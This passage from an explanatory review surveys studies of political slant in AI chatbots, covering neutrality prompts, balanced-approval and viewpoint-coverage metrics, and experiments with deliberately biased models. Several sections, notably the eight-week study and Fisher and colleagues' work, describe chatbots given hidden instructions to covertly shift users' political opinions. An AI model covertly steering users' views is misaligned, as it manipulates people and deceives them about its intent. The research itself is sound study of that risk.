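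The team repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025. Hall describes the results in *AI's Political Architecture*, where he also discloses that Meta pays him for advice on unrelated matters. This time readers rated Grok the furthest left, and Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable lean. Republicans again saw the most slant, but Democrats also saw a left lean in three of the five main models. However, readers rated an answer from Amazon's Nova on the death penalty as leaning fairly far right.

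Companies have since replaced these models, so the rankings apply to the 2025 versions. The nearest comparison for newer models is Schaul's June 2026 test, in which OpenAI's model again leaned furthest left and Google's was again the most even. DeepSeek's earlier model was rated near neutral, but its V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers, compared with 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. DeepSeek's model may have changed, or the difference may come from the method, because Schaul sorted very short answers by hand instead of asking the public to rate them.

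### Asking a model to be neutral

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also tested a remedy by instructing models to take a neutral stance and showing readers the new answers. Perceived slant fell, mostly among Republicans. Harrison reports that readers also rated the neutral answers higher in quality and were more likely to trust them. Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models again.

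A Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments for both sides and mentioned that states remain divided. Neutral answers also used words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful" more often. Readers may have responded to the second side's arguments, the cautious vocabulary or both, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

In the late-summer ratings, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated the quality of answers much higher when readers had scored those answers as unslanted. Partisans liked answers slanted their way more than other people did, but they still preferred unslanted ones. Hall concludes that Americans on the whole do not want a chatbot that echoes their views. This evidence is weaker than the test of the neutrality instruction because readers supplied both the quality and slant ratings, and someone who thinks an answer is good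 may call it unslanted for that reason.

### Milder words or a different framing

An experiment with news headlines comes closer to separating the effect of vocabulary from that of substance. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) analysed the responses of 176 Republicans to ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning American network. They chose the ten that an earlier group of conservatives had trusted least. Each participant saw some original headlines and some in which OpenAI's o3-mini had replaced emotional words with milder ones, such as "attack" with "criticism".

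People can evidently notice that a text is less biased without trusting it more. The milder words had no effect on how trustworthy or complete readers found the headlines, or on their willingness to consider the writer's view. But when another 100 conservatives saw both versions side by side, they rated the milder ones slightly less biased, at 59.4 out of 100 compared with 63.1.

In a second experiment, Feroz and Kunst also let the model change the framing. Its instructions included an example in which "None of us are safe from a lawless White House" became "Concerns grow over unlawful actions by the current White House". Conservatives found the reframed headlines more trustworthy and more complete, and were more willing to engage with them. Liberals did not react negatively to them.

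The instructions also told the model to use "a conservative communication style", so conservatives may have responded to language designed for them rather than to the removal of bias. The reframing in the example also weakens the claim, because it reports that people are concerned instead of stating that nobody is safe. The experiment shows that deeper rewriting can raise trust across party lines, but it does not show that neutrality was the reason.

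### Approval from people who disagree

An answer can avoid slant and still satisfy nobody, as when a model refuses to discuss guns and leaves both Ruth and Dale without an answer. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, published in May 2026 by researchers mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, therefore defines a neutral answer as one that people on opposing sides approve of as highly and as equally as possible.

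The Berkeley researchers used 200 prompts, ten on each of 20 issues, almost all taken from Reddit posts. Some were neutral, such as "What are your opinions on gun control?" Others were politically charged, such as "How does raising minimum wage to $15 an hour benefit anyone?" The researchers collected eight answers to each prompt, each up to about 150 words long. Five were default answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer arguing for the policy, one against it and one balanced answer.

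GPT-5.4 wrote each balanced answer by condensing the two one-sided answers into paragraphs of equal length. It added an opening that addressed the question and a closing that described the trade-offs without taking a side. Within an issue, each side's case came first in half of the balanced answers.

The 7,434 participants each stated a position on four issues, read one answer on each issue and rated their agreement with seven statements per answer, which produced 208,152 ratings. The main statement was "I approve of this AI response". The researchers scored strong disagreement as 0, a neutral rating as 0.5, agreement as 0.75 and strong agreement as 1.

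The researchers grouped people by their position on each issue, not by party. A Republican who wants stricter gun laws counts as liberal on guns and may count as conservative on taxes. This matters because most participants gave a mix of liberal and conservative positions. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had especially little to do with the usual left–right divide.

### Maximum equal approval

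The average scores across all 20 issues were:

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

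The first step in finding the answer with maximum equal approval is to remove every answer that another one beats. One answer beats another if it scores higher with one side and at least as high with the other. Claude's default answer beats Gemini's and Grok's by scoring higher with both sides, and Llama's by scoring higher with conservatives and the same with liberals. The remaining answers, which economists call the Pareto frontier, are Claude's default, GPT's default, the two one-sided answers and the balanced one.

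The second step selects the remaining answer with the smallest gap between the two sides. This is the balanced answer, with a gap of 0.01, compared with 0.06 for Claude's default, 0.12 for GPT's default and more than 0.25 for each one-sided answer. Grok's default also has a gap of 0.01, but the first step eliminated it because both sides liked other answers more. A test that measured only the gap would have rated Grok's default and the balanced answer equally.

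The averages illustrate the method, which the paper applies to each issue separately. The balanced answer passed the first step on 17 of the 20 issues and won on 12. GPT's and Gemini's default answers won on three issues each, and Claude's won on two. Grok's default answer reached the frontier on only one issue.

The results for individual issues are less certain than the overall pattern. Across 20 issues and eight kinds of answer, each combination had an average of about 186 readers, or roughly 93 per side. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, chance can move a side's average by about 0.06 in either direction. A narrow win on one issue could therefore be luck, but 12 wins by the same kind of answer are unlikely to be.

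GPT-5.4 wrote both its default answer and the balanced one, so comparing them is the fairest way to measure the effect of the balanced format. Approval rose by 0.08 among conservatives with the balanced answer and fell by 0.03 among liberals, who had rated the default higher than conservatives did. The two groups' nearly equal scores for the balanced answer suggest that conservatives did not simply rate all AI-written answers more harshly.

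Grok's average gap was small, but its answers leaned in different directions depending on the issue. The liberal side approved more of its default answers on abortion, affirmative action and a universal basic income, while the conservative side approved more of those on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy. Even models that leaned liberal overall did not do so on every issue. On school vouchers and the legal protection of hate speech, conservatives approved of most models' default answers more than liberals did.

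In 2025, readers rated Grok among the most left-leaning models. The Berkeley researchers tested a newer version and asked a different question, so the two results are compatible. Approval also depends on more than perceived slant. A conservative might see no slant in Grok's answer and still think it a poor one.

### The cost of balance

A company might worry that partisans would leave a balanced chatbot for one that agrees with them. Their ratings give an idea of how tempted they might be. Both conservatives and liberals rated the balanced answer about 8% lower than the one that argued their side. Conservatives gave the two answers 0.68 and 0.74, and liberals gave them 0.69 and 0.75.

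Approval dropped much more on some issues. It was 26% lower among conservatives on abortion and 14% lower among liberals on moving money from the police to social services. The Berkeley researchers attribute these drops to readers who objected to any mention of the other side's case. Their explanation is plausible, but the balanced answer also gave each side much less space. A reader who opposes abortion got one short paragraph for their side instead of a 150-word argument. Testing a balanced answer with two full-length arguments would show how much of the drop came from the shorter arguments.

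Fairness ratings followed a different pattern from approval ratings. Agreement with "This AI response is fair" was at most 2% lower for the balanced answer than for the answer on the reader's own side. Readers evidently thought an answer that argued only for their side was about as fair as one that covered both. Ruth, for example, would probably have called the one-sided reply about background checks fair. A company that asks users whether its answers are fair may therefore learn mainly whether users agree with those answers.

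Participants strongly disliked balanced answers in 4% of readings, default answers in 7% and one-sided answers in 14%. Strong dislike means an average of 0.25 or less over the seven statements. Participants also explained their likes and dislikes in their own words. An AI classifier found a complaint about false balance in 10% of the comments from people who disliked a balanced answer. One reader wrote "There are not two sides of this coin" in rejecting the balanced answer on school vouchers.

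Few people made that complaint. Participants read about 3,700 balanced answers, so 4% is roughly 150 readings, and a tenth of those is about 15. The classifier found a different complaint, that the answer was one-sided, in 45% of the comments on disliked balanced answers, even though each answer gave both sides equal space. This looks like the hostile media effect, but only among a small minority of readers.

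### Approval and trust

Participants also rated two statements about the model behind the answer, that they could trust it and that they would turn to it again with another question. They agreed with these less than with "I approve of this AI response", but people who approved of an answer also tended to trust the AI and say they would use it. The balanced answer again scored high on both statements, with a small gap between the sides. The Berkeley researchers conclude that an AI designed for maximum equal approval would win trust on all sides.

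The conclusion goes further than the evidence. Each participant rated all seven statements on one screen, next to the answer, so a single good or bad impression could have determined every rating. The researchers think the statements about the answer all measure much the same thing. Someone who agrees, after reading 150 words, that an unnamed AI can be trusted would not necessarily accept its next answer without checking. Dale, for example, could tick "agree" and still look up how many gun sales a background check stops.

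### Counting the viewpoints in an answer

Balanced answers that present two sides leave out people who hold neither position. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes the OvertonScore, which counts how many reasonable viewpoints an answer represents. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.

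In the study, 1,208 Americans each considered three of 60 questions. For each question, they wrote their own view, voted on at least ten statements by other people, and rated from 1 to 5 how well answers from eight models represented their perspective. A computer program grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer counted as covering a viewpoint if that group's average rating was at least 4.

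On stricter gun control versus broad gun rights, the program found six viewpoints. Suppose an answer covers only the demand for stricter laws, held by about 61% of participants, and a mixed position held by about 5%. Its score is

2 / 6 = 0.33

A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it, and gives 0.61 + 0.05 = 0.66. In the first version, a view held by one person in 20 counts as much as the majority's, while the second hardly penalizes an answer for leaving out small groups.

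On average, the models covered between 35% and 41% of viewpoints. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models represented it raised the figure to only 69%. About 60 people rated the answers to each question, so a viewpoint held by 5% of them was held by about three people, and one person's rating could decide whether an answer counted as covering it.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues took some of their questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, which let them compare viewpoint coverage with perceived slant. Among the seven models compared, those that covered more viewpoints tended to look more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and closeness to neutral. OpenAI's o4-mini covered the most viewpoints on these questions, yet readers in the earlier study had ranked it the second most slanted. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a bland, centrist answer can seem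 neutral because it leaves out minority views, while an answer that includes them may look biased by comparison.

If so, developers would have to choose between answers that look neutral and answers that represent more people. But the correlation is very imprecise because it is based on only seven models. By the usual formula, its 95% interval runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, which is compatible with a strong trade-off, no trade-off, or the opposite pattern.

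The Berkeley researchers object that adding a viewpoint can never lower an OvertonScore, even though readers may tire of a longer answer or dislike what it adds. Their own method also has a weakness, because it assumes that two sides are enough. The choice between the two methods depends partly on what the answer is for. A voter deciding on a ballot measure has two options and may need only the best case for each. Someone exploring gun policy would lose more if an answer left out four of the six viewpoints. Nobody has yet shown that wider coverage increases trust, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues leave that question to future work.

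### When a true answer looks slanted

All these measures depend on readers' judgement, and readers can mistake an accurate statement for a partisan one. A developer who adjusts a model to suit readers' ratings could therefore make it less accurate.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall reply that they chose topics where people disagree mainly about values, so facts alone could not settle them. They also note that Democrats, Republicans and independents all saw slant on many topics. If readers were only rejecting unwelcome facts, we would expect Democrats to have called fewer answers left-leaning.

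The first part of the reply reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Whether to raise the minimum wage is partly a question of values, but an answer will usually make claims about jobs and prices, which can be right or wrong. The second part is stronger but not decisive, because members of both parties can share a mistaken belief. They can also recognize a statement as typical of Democrats without thinking it false. In that case, calling an answer left-leaning correctly describes who tends to say such things but isn't evidence of an error.

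Hall accepts that neutrality is sometimes the wrong goal. His example is from February 2024, when Gemini would not choose between Hitler and Elon Musk's memes when asked which had harmed society more. Hall thinks a model should lay out the main perspectives when values conflict or the evidence is mixed, but state the conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming. He admits that deciding which questions are settled is very difficult.

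The Berkeley researchers also chose questions of value, asking, for instance, about a carbon tax rather than whether the climate is changing. They hypothesize that maximum equal approval will favour accuracy, because the side hurt by a misleading argument will object to it. This would work only for errors that readers recognize, and most people cannot tell a sound statistic from an invented one on an unfamiliar policy.

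### From a paid survey to a real user

Participants in these studies rated answers to questions that someone else had chosen. In the Berkeley survey, they earned between $2.25 and $3 for about ten minutes' work, had to imagine that an AI had given the response, and were not using it to decide how to vote. People who ask their own questions might be more demanding, particularly if they ask in anger. Even readers who had not written the prompts approved less of answers to charged prompts than of answers to neutral ones.

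The participants were also unrepresentative of the public. The Berkeley sample came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and was younger and more female than the country as a whole. The researchers deliberately recruited slightly more conservatives than liberals. Analyzing the two groups separately keeps that imbalance from skewing the results, but it doesn't correct for differences between people who take online surveys and people who don't.

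A single reading also cannot show how trust develops over time. A user who gets balanced answers for a month may come to rely on the chatbot or become bored with it. Real users also usually know the source of an answer, while people in a blind test don't. Dale might rate a balanced answer 0.75 in a blind test and much lower on a page with the logo of a company he dislikes.

### Replacing readers with models

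Surveys of this size cost too much to repeat for every new model, so developers mostly use AI graders for their own bias tests. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that models could write more neutral answers when asked but could not judge slant the way human readers did.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues had more success using Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict people's ratings. Its predictions ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human raters did, with a rank correlation of 0.88. But Gemini was given what each person had written about the issue and how that person had rated other answers. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.70 for averaging the person's other ratings, so Gemini improved little on that average. Its predictions also gave Claude the highest coverage of the eight models, while human ratings put Claude second from the bottom.

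Feroz and Kunst used six OpenAI models to simulate their participants, matching their age, politics and other traits. The simulated Republicans responded strongly to the milder wording that had no effect on real ones. In the second experiment, three of the six models predicted that liberals would react against the reframed headlines, but the real liberals did not.

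## Experiments with deliberately biased models

Blind ratings show how readers see a model's answers, but they cannot isolate the effect of its politics, because the answers also differ in length, wording and quality. Researchers can avoid this problem by biasing a model themselves and comparing how people respond to left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral versions. Some studies ask people how much they trust the model, and others measure whether its answers change people's opinions. The results seem to conflict, because people trust a model more when it shares their politics, but models with the opposite lean also change their opinions.

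### Trust in a model that agrees

*How do people react to political bias in generative Artificial Intelligence?* (Messer, 2025) reports three experiments in which 513 people reacted to politically biased text and images from AI. People who thought the content matched their own politics accepted the AI more readily and relied on it more. They were also more willing to give it access to sensitive functions on their smartphones and to support its use in approving loans and moderating social media.

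A chatbot's opinion on immigration doesn't indicate how safely it would handle a phone's contacts, so this extra trust looks poorly calibrated. Messer attributes the trust to people treating the AI as a social actor and taking agreement as a sign of objectivity. If so, Dale would see a right-leaning chatbot as fairer than the others, rather than biased in his favour, and would let it do more for him. However, the finding concerns perceived agreement, and people who already like an AI may be quicker to think it shares their views.

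A smaller experiment added a moderate option. For *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025), researchers told versions of ChatGPT to answer as a liberal Democrat, a moderate independent or a conservative Republican, with three citations or none. Each participant saw six screenshots of answers on divisive subjects such as gun laws and abortion. They rated their trust in the chatbot's performance (its competence and reliability) and their moral trust in it (whether it was ethical, open and well-meaning). The analysis covers the 66 participants who called themselves liberal or conservative. For someone with an average disposition to trust chatbots, the estimates for answers without citations were:

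| Answer | Trust in performance (out of 7) | Moral trust (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the reader's views | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Moderate | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Confirmed the reader's views | 5.2 | 5.3 |

Disagreement lowered both moral trust in the chatbot and trust in its performance, but it lowered moral trust more. Answer quality is unlikely to explain this, because the same liberal answers that challenged conservatives confirmed the views of liberals. Moderate answers earned about as much trust as partisan answers on the reader's own side, which resembles the small loss of approval that the Berkeley researchers found for balanced answers. Quality could explain the trust in moderate answers, because they did not agree with some readers and challenge others.

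Citations made no reliable difference to either kind of trust, whereas Ding and colleagues found that citations raised trust in answers to people's own questions. Readers who reject a political answer may also reject its sources. The participants also saw screenshots, so they had no links to open, and a small effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 66.

### The party label and the opinion

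People might like a chatbot because it presents itself as a member of their party or because it agrees with them. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* separated these two factors. Its 1,983 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, each picked an issue that mattered to them and wrote down their view. They then discussed it for up to four exchanges with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's party and, separately, whether it agreed with the participant.

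People were most satisfied with a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 0.80 points lower when a chatbot from their own party disagreed, but only 0.28 points lower when one from the other party agreed, so agreement evidently mattered more to satisfaction than the party label did. The label had more influence on people's willingness to discuss politics in the future with the group the chatbot represented. That willingness was 0.23 points lower when their own party's chatbot disagreed and 0.63 points lower when the other party's chatbot agreed.

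The conversations did not measurably moderate or harden people's positions on their chosen issue, but they did change how people felt about the parties. Before the conversation, participants rated their own party 47.5 points warmer than the other on a 100-point scale. Talking with an agreeable opponent reduced that gap by 5.3 points relative to talking with an agreeable ally, mainly because people warmed to the other party. Talking with a disagreeable ally reduced it by 3.1 points, mainly because people cooled toward their own. When 1,627 participants answered again at least four weeks later, almost all these differences had disappeared.

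An openly partisan chatbot can also help people learn what the other party thinks. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 people spent ten minutes questioning a chatbot about environmental policy while it played a typical member of the other party. Their estimates of that party's views became more accurate (d = 0.46), and they felt 4.3 points warmer toward it on a 100-point scale. Democrats, who started with larger misperceptions, improved more than Republicans. The study compared the same people's answers before and after the chat, so part of the change may come from answering the questions twice.

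### Opinions and budgets

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested the effects of bias that participants weren't told about. They randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The versions differed only in hidden text that the researchers added to each message. On the Political Compass test, the neutral version declined to take a stance on 76% of the statements, the conservative version on 6% and the liberal version on none.

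In the first task, participants gave their opinions on two little-known subjects before and after asking the model about them. Conservatives usually support one of the subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Liberals usually support the other, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a law against trade in illegally taken wildlife.

Fisher and colleagues estimated how much each biased version changed the odds of a shift to the right, compared with the neutral version. Their regression produces a coefficient for each group, which an exponential turns into a multiplier for the odds. For Democrats who asked the conservative version about a conservative subject, the coefficient was 0.98:

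multiplier = exp(0.98) = 2.7

A multiplier above 1 means a shift to the right, and one below 1 a shift to the left. The same calculation for the other groups gives:

| Participants | Version of the model | Conservative subject | Liberal subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Liberal | 0.43 | 1.0 (not reliable) |
| Democrats | Conservative | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Republicans | Liberal | 0.45 | 1.2 (not reliable) |
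| Republicans | Conservative | 1.2 (not reliable) | 4.1 |

In three of the four cases where the model's bias opposed the participants' party, participants moved toward the model's position. The exception was Republicans who asked the liberal version about a liberal subject. The neutral version had already moved both parties to the left on that subject, so the liberal version added little. A plain description of an unfamiliar law can evidently be persuasive, so a neutral control group doesn't show what people would have thought without a chatbot. Republicans who asked the conservative version about a conservative subject probably had little room to move because they already supported it.

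In the second task, participants acted as mayor and divided money among four services. The model commented on their first budget, they discussed it, and they submitted a final one. The average changes, in percentage points of the budget, were largest when the model came from the other side:

| Participants and model | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative version | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
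| Republicans, liberal version | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

These changes differed reliably from those in the neutral group only in education and veterans' services for Democrats, and in education and public safety for Republicans. The budget task is a closer test of reliance on the model than an opinion question is, because people acted on the model's advice, although the budget was hypothetical. People also asked for the model's opinion more often in the budget task (48%) than in the first task (about 6%), where about 81% began by asking what the subject was.

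About 54% of the people who used a biased version of the model recognized that it was biased, and recognizing the bias did not measurably reduce the model's influence on them. This is limited evidence because the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice bias, and people the model persuaded may be less likely to call it biased. The researchers also acknowledge that the sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

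The evidence that knowledge of AI protects people is even weaker. Fisher and colleagues compared participants who said they knew more about AI than the general population with those who said they knew less. They made 12 comparisons, covering two kinds of subject and four parts of the budget for each of two parties, and report one clear difference and two marginal ones. Chance alone would produce about one result that was marginal or better. The clear difference concerned Democrats' opinions on conservative subjects. But the researchers had entered AI knowledge as a control variable, so its coefficient mainly reflects that knowledgeable Democrats shifted further left than other Democrats. That would be resistance to the conservative version but not to the liberal one. Fisher and colleagues call the finding a hypothesis for further research, although their conclusion recommends AI education.

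### A lean from training and a lean from a prompt

Fisher and colleagues instructed their models to be partisan, so their study doesn't show whether the milder lean of an ordinary chatbot has any effect. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) compared instructed and default bias in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. Their 1,912 participants read summaries of two American events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. The researchers randomly assigned each person to read Wikipedia's text or one of three versions by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They told the model only to write as a historian and teacher for the default version, and gave it political opinions drawn from survey data to produce the liberal and conservative versions. All the summaries were factually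 accurate.

Participants then answered questions about related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47, readers of the default summaries 3.57 (d = 0.14), readers of the liberal summaries 3.67 (d = 0.28), and readers of the conservative summaries 3.36 (d = −0.13). On these two events, GPT-4o's lean from training moved opinion about half as far as an instruction to be liberal did, and about as far as an instruction to be conservative did.

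The effect of the default summaries is small, and it was reliable only for all readers together, not for liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. The comparison also shows only that GPT-4o's text had a more liberal effect than Wikipedia's, not how far it was from neutral, because Wikipedia's text may have its own lean. However, Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to frame a wide range of similar events in a liberal way, even without the instruction to write as a historian.

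Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, expected such short texts to have no effect, according to *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026). He thinks an effect was possible because the events were obscure, and that summaries of the September 11, 2001 attacks would probably have changed nothing. He also suggests that small effects might add up over many uses of a chatbot, which an experiment with a single reading cannot test.

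The liberal summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, while the conservative summaries reliably moved only conservatives. Motivated reasoning would explain why liberals resisted the conservative text, but not why conservatives accepted the liberal text. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instruction made the model's writing less persuasive because it conflicted with the lean the model acquired in training. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, however, the conservative version of GPT-3.5 had the largest effects and moved both Democrats and Republicans.

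### Fact-checks from the left and the right

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* tested biased models on claims that are true or false. The researchers built a left-wing and a right-wing chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They told each bot to express its side's principles and let it search only news outlets from that side, although it also had to cite professional fact-checkers where possible. Participants could see each bot's political lean, unlike those in the experiment by Fisher and colleagues. Each bot's introduction named typical outlets, such as *The Guardian* and *Mother Jones* for the left and Fox News and Breitbart for the right, and coloured labels marked its citations as left or right. Most participants correctly identified which side a bot was on.

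In the first of two experiments, 412 people used both bots, and in the second, 293 people chose one. The average changes in people's trust in a headline after they asked a bot about it, on the five-point scale, were:

| Headline and verdict | People who used both bots | People who chose a bot |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, bot rated it true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, bot rated it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
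| False headline, bot rated it false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, bot rated it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When a bot called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when the bot correctly called it true. People resisted somewhat more when a bot endorsed a false headline, but they still moved toward the wrong answer. Because the bots were right about 80% to 91% of the time, following them helped people more often than it hurt. But the bots could use professional fact-checks, and people would presumably follow a less accurate bot too. An "unverifiable" verdict also generally reduced trust, even in some true headlines, so a cautious bot could make accurate news look doubtful.

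Whether the bot shared the participant's politics made little difference. For false headlines, the researchers found no effect of the political distance between the person and the bot. For true headlines, trust rose slightly more with a congruent bot, and the gap widened when the headline itself favoured the other side. The researchers measured both distances on seven-point scales, and their regression for the first experiment gives

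effect of one more point of distance from the bot = 0.099 − 0.051 × distance from the headline

If Dale checks a true headline that is four points from his own politics, each extra point of distance between him and the bot changes the effect on his trust by 0.099 − 0.204 = −0.105. A bot that seems three points further away would raise his trust by about 0.3 less. The average rise was 0.93, so the more distant bot would probably still persuade him.

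When the researchers directly compared bots on headlines that exactly matched a person's politics, they found no reliable difference. For such a headline, the formula gives the distant bot a small advantage with Dale, which would fit the theory that a source is more convincing when it goes against its political lean. The penalty for distant bots on distant headlines was clear only in comparison with bots that people saw as in between. That penalty also depends on how people perceived the bots, which the researchers could not assign at random.

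Politics had a much larger effect on which bot people chose. About 89% of liberals and 75% of moderates picked the left bot, while 64% of conservatives picked the right one. Republicans and Democrats on X had split similarly between Grok and Perplexity. In this case, conservatives who chose a bot for its politics were somewhat more likely to get a wrong or inconclusive verdict, because the right bot correctly rated 80% to 86% of true headlines, compared with 88% to 91% for the left bot.

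### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

In most of these experiments, people had to discuss politics with the model. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* instead gave registered voters a general-purpose chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, the study randomly assigned 3,160 people to groups. One group's chatbot received a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others kept the ordinary version for eight weeks, and some of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

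Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no vote about a payment of $1,500 a month, the researchers estimate a shift of 1 percentage point from the hidden persuasion and 21 from the open conversation, though the 1-point estimate is compatible with no change.

One reason for the difference is that 40% of the people with the biased chatbot never saw it mention the subject. The hidden instruction raised the share who had at least one conversation containing the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those people, its effect on them was

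0.034 / 0.51 = 0.067 standard deviations

That is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The arguments were also shorter, with 54 words about a basic income in a typical hidden conversation compared with 212 in the open one. A similar hidden instruction had a larger effect when the researchers paid people to discuss a set subject. A version that favoured social media moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained after three weeks.

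People with the biased chatbot trusted it about as much as the others trusted theirs, with a difference of 0.026 standard deviations (interval −0.035 to 0.087). Yet they rated it as more biased and more intent on persuading them, each by about 0.12 or 0.13 standard deviations, and were less willing to recommend it or continue using it. They sent about as many messages as the others, but the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week.

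### Why people follow models they trust less

The trust ratings explain part of the conflict. The 66 liberals and conservatives trusted answers they disagreed with less, but still rated them slightly above the middle of the scale. Someone with that much trust has reason to take an argument seriously. People also have more room to change their opinions when they use a model biased against their views, because a model biased toward their views often tells them what they already believe. In the earlier example with two readers of one report, the reader who came to trust the source less also changed their opinion more.

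Distrust may also act mainly before a conversation begins, by leading people to avoid the model. Researchers remove that option when they assign people a model. Given a choice, most liberals and conservatives in the fact-checking experiment chose the bot that shared their politics, and users of the hidden persuader became less willing to continue with it. A partisan model could therefore persuade people in an experiment but have little effect on political opponents in ordinary life, because they would seldom use it.

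People's failure to notice the bias may also help explain the results for the history summaries, where every statement was accurate and the lean lay in framing and emphasis. It cannot be the whole explanation, because people in the fact-checking experiment could see each bot's politics and still followed its verdicts. In the eight-week study, people rated the chatbot that openly tried to persuade them 1.28 standard deviations more biased than one that discussed autumn, but it still changed their minds. Warning people about a bias beforehand is a different test, because researchers can randomly assign who gets the warning.

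The content of an answer can persuade people who doubt its source. In Fisher and colleagues' first task, most participants knew little about the subject and used the model to learn about it. In the budget task, the biased and neutral versions used broadly similar persuasion techniques but emphasized different considerations. The conservative version's arguments focused on citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal version's focused on equity and vulnerable residents. A Democrat can accept that veterans deserve support without adopting conservative politics. None of these experiments varied the quality of the arguments while holding the model's lean constant, so they cannot show how much of the effect came from good arguments and how much from one-sided selection.

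The difference between facts and values could explain several of the results. Fact-checks worked almost regardless of the bot's politics, and people can accept that a headline is true without changing their principles. On divisive political questions, disagreement reduced moral trust most. Participants talked to the party-labelled chatbots about issues they had chosen because they cared about them, and their positions did not change. But familiarity with the issues explains much of this equally well. Covenant marriage and a basic income also involve values, and models changed opinions on both, probably because few people had firm views about them. Researchers could test the two explanations by having one biased model discuss both the facts and the values involved in a familiar issue.

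### What a prompt cannot test

Except for GPT-4o's default history summaries, wherever these studies describe how a model was biased, the slant came from a prompt, sometimes combined with a filter on sources. Prompts are easy to write, and researchers can reverse the slant without changing the underlying model. But prompts can also make answers far more one-sided than the ones people normally get. Fisher and colleagues' partisan versions almost never declined to take a stance, whereas many commercial models often refuse or present both sides. The large effects are therefore better evidence of what a company or campaign could do on purpose than of what happens when someone asks an ordinary chatbot about gun laws.

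Prompts also don't remove the lean a model learned in training. A model told to be conservative may combine conservative conclusions with examples and emphasis it learned from left-leaning text, so the "left" and "right" versions may not be equally biased in opposite directions. The history study lets us compare bias from prompts with bias from training, but only for one model and two events. A fuller test would train copies of one model toward opposite leans and check that their answers matched in accuracy and length before giving them to users.

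The researchers in the eight-week study changed only the system prompt and told the chatbot to be restrained. They note that post-training can also make a model more persuasive, so a determined company might influence users more than they did. They also point out that such an effort would have to show up in the chatbot's answers, where outside auditors could look for it by asking the same questions repeatedly.

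## Experiments that tell users about bias or intent

Fisher and colleagues had to rely on participants to notice a model's bias themselves. Several other teams have randomly assigned people to be told something about a chatbot or the author of a text. Some people were told only that the source was an AI. Others were told that it might be biased, that it leaned against their party, or that it had instructions to persuade them. Some of these disclosures had no effect, and others cut the chatbot's influence by about half.

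### Telling people that the source is an AI

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a short argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the arguments. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the text, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

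The arguments shifted support by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label made no reliable difference. Messages with the label shifted support by an estimated 0.11 points more than messages with no label (interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label could have reduced the effect by at most about a fifth. The label also did not change how accurate readers thought the message was or whether they would share it.

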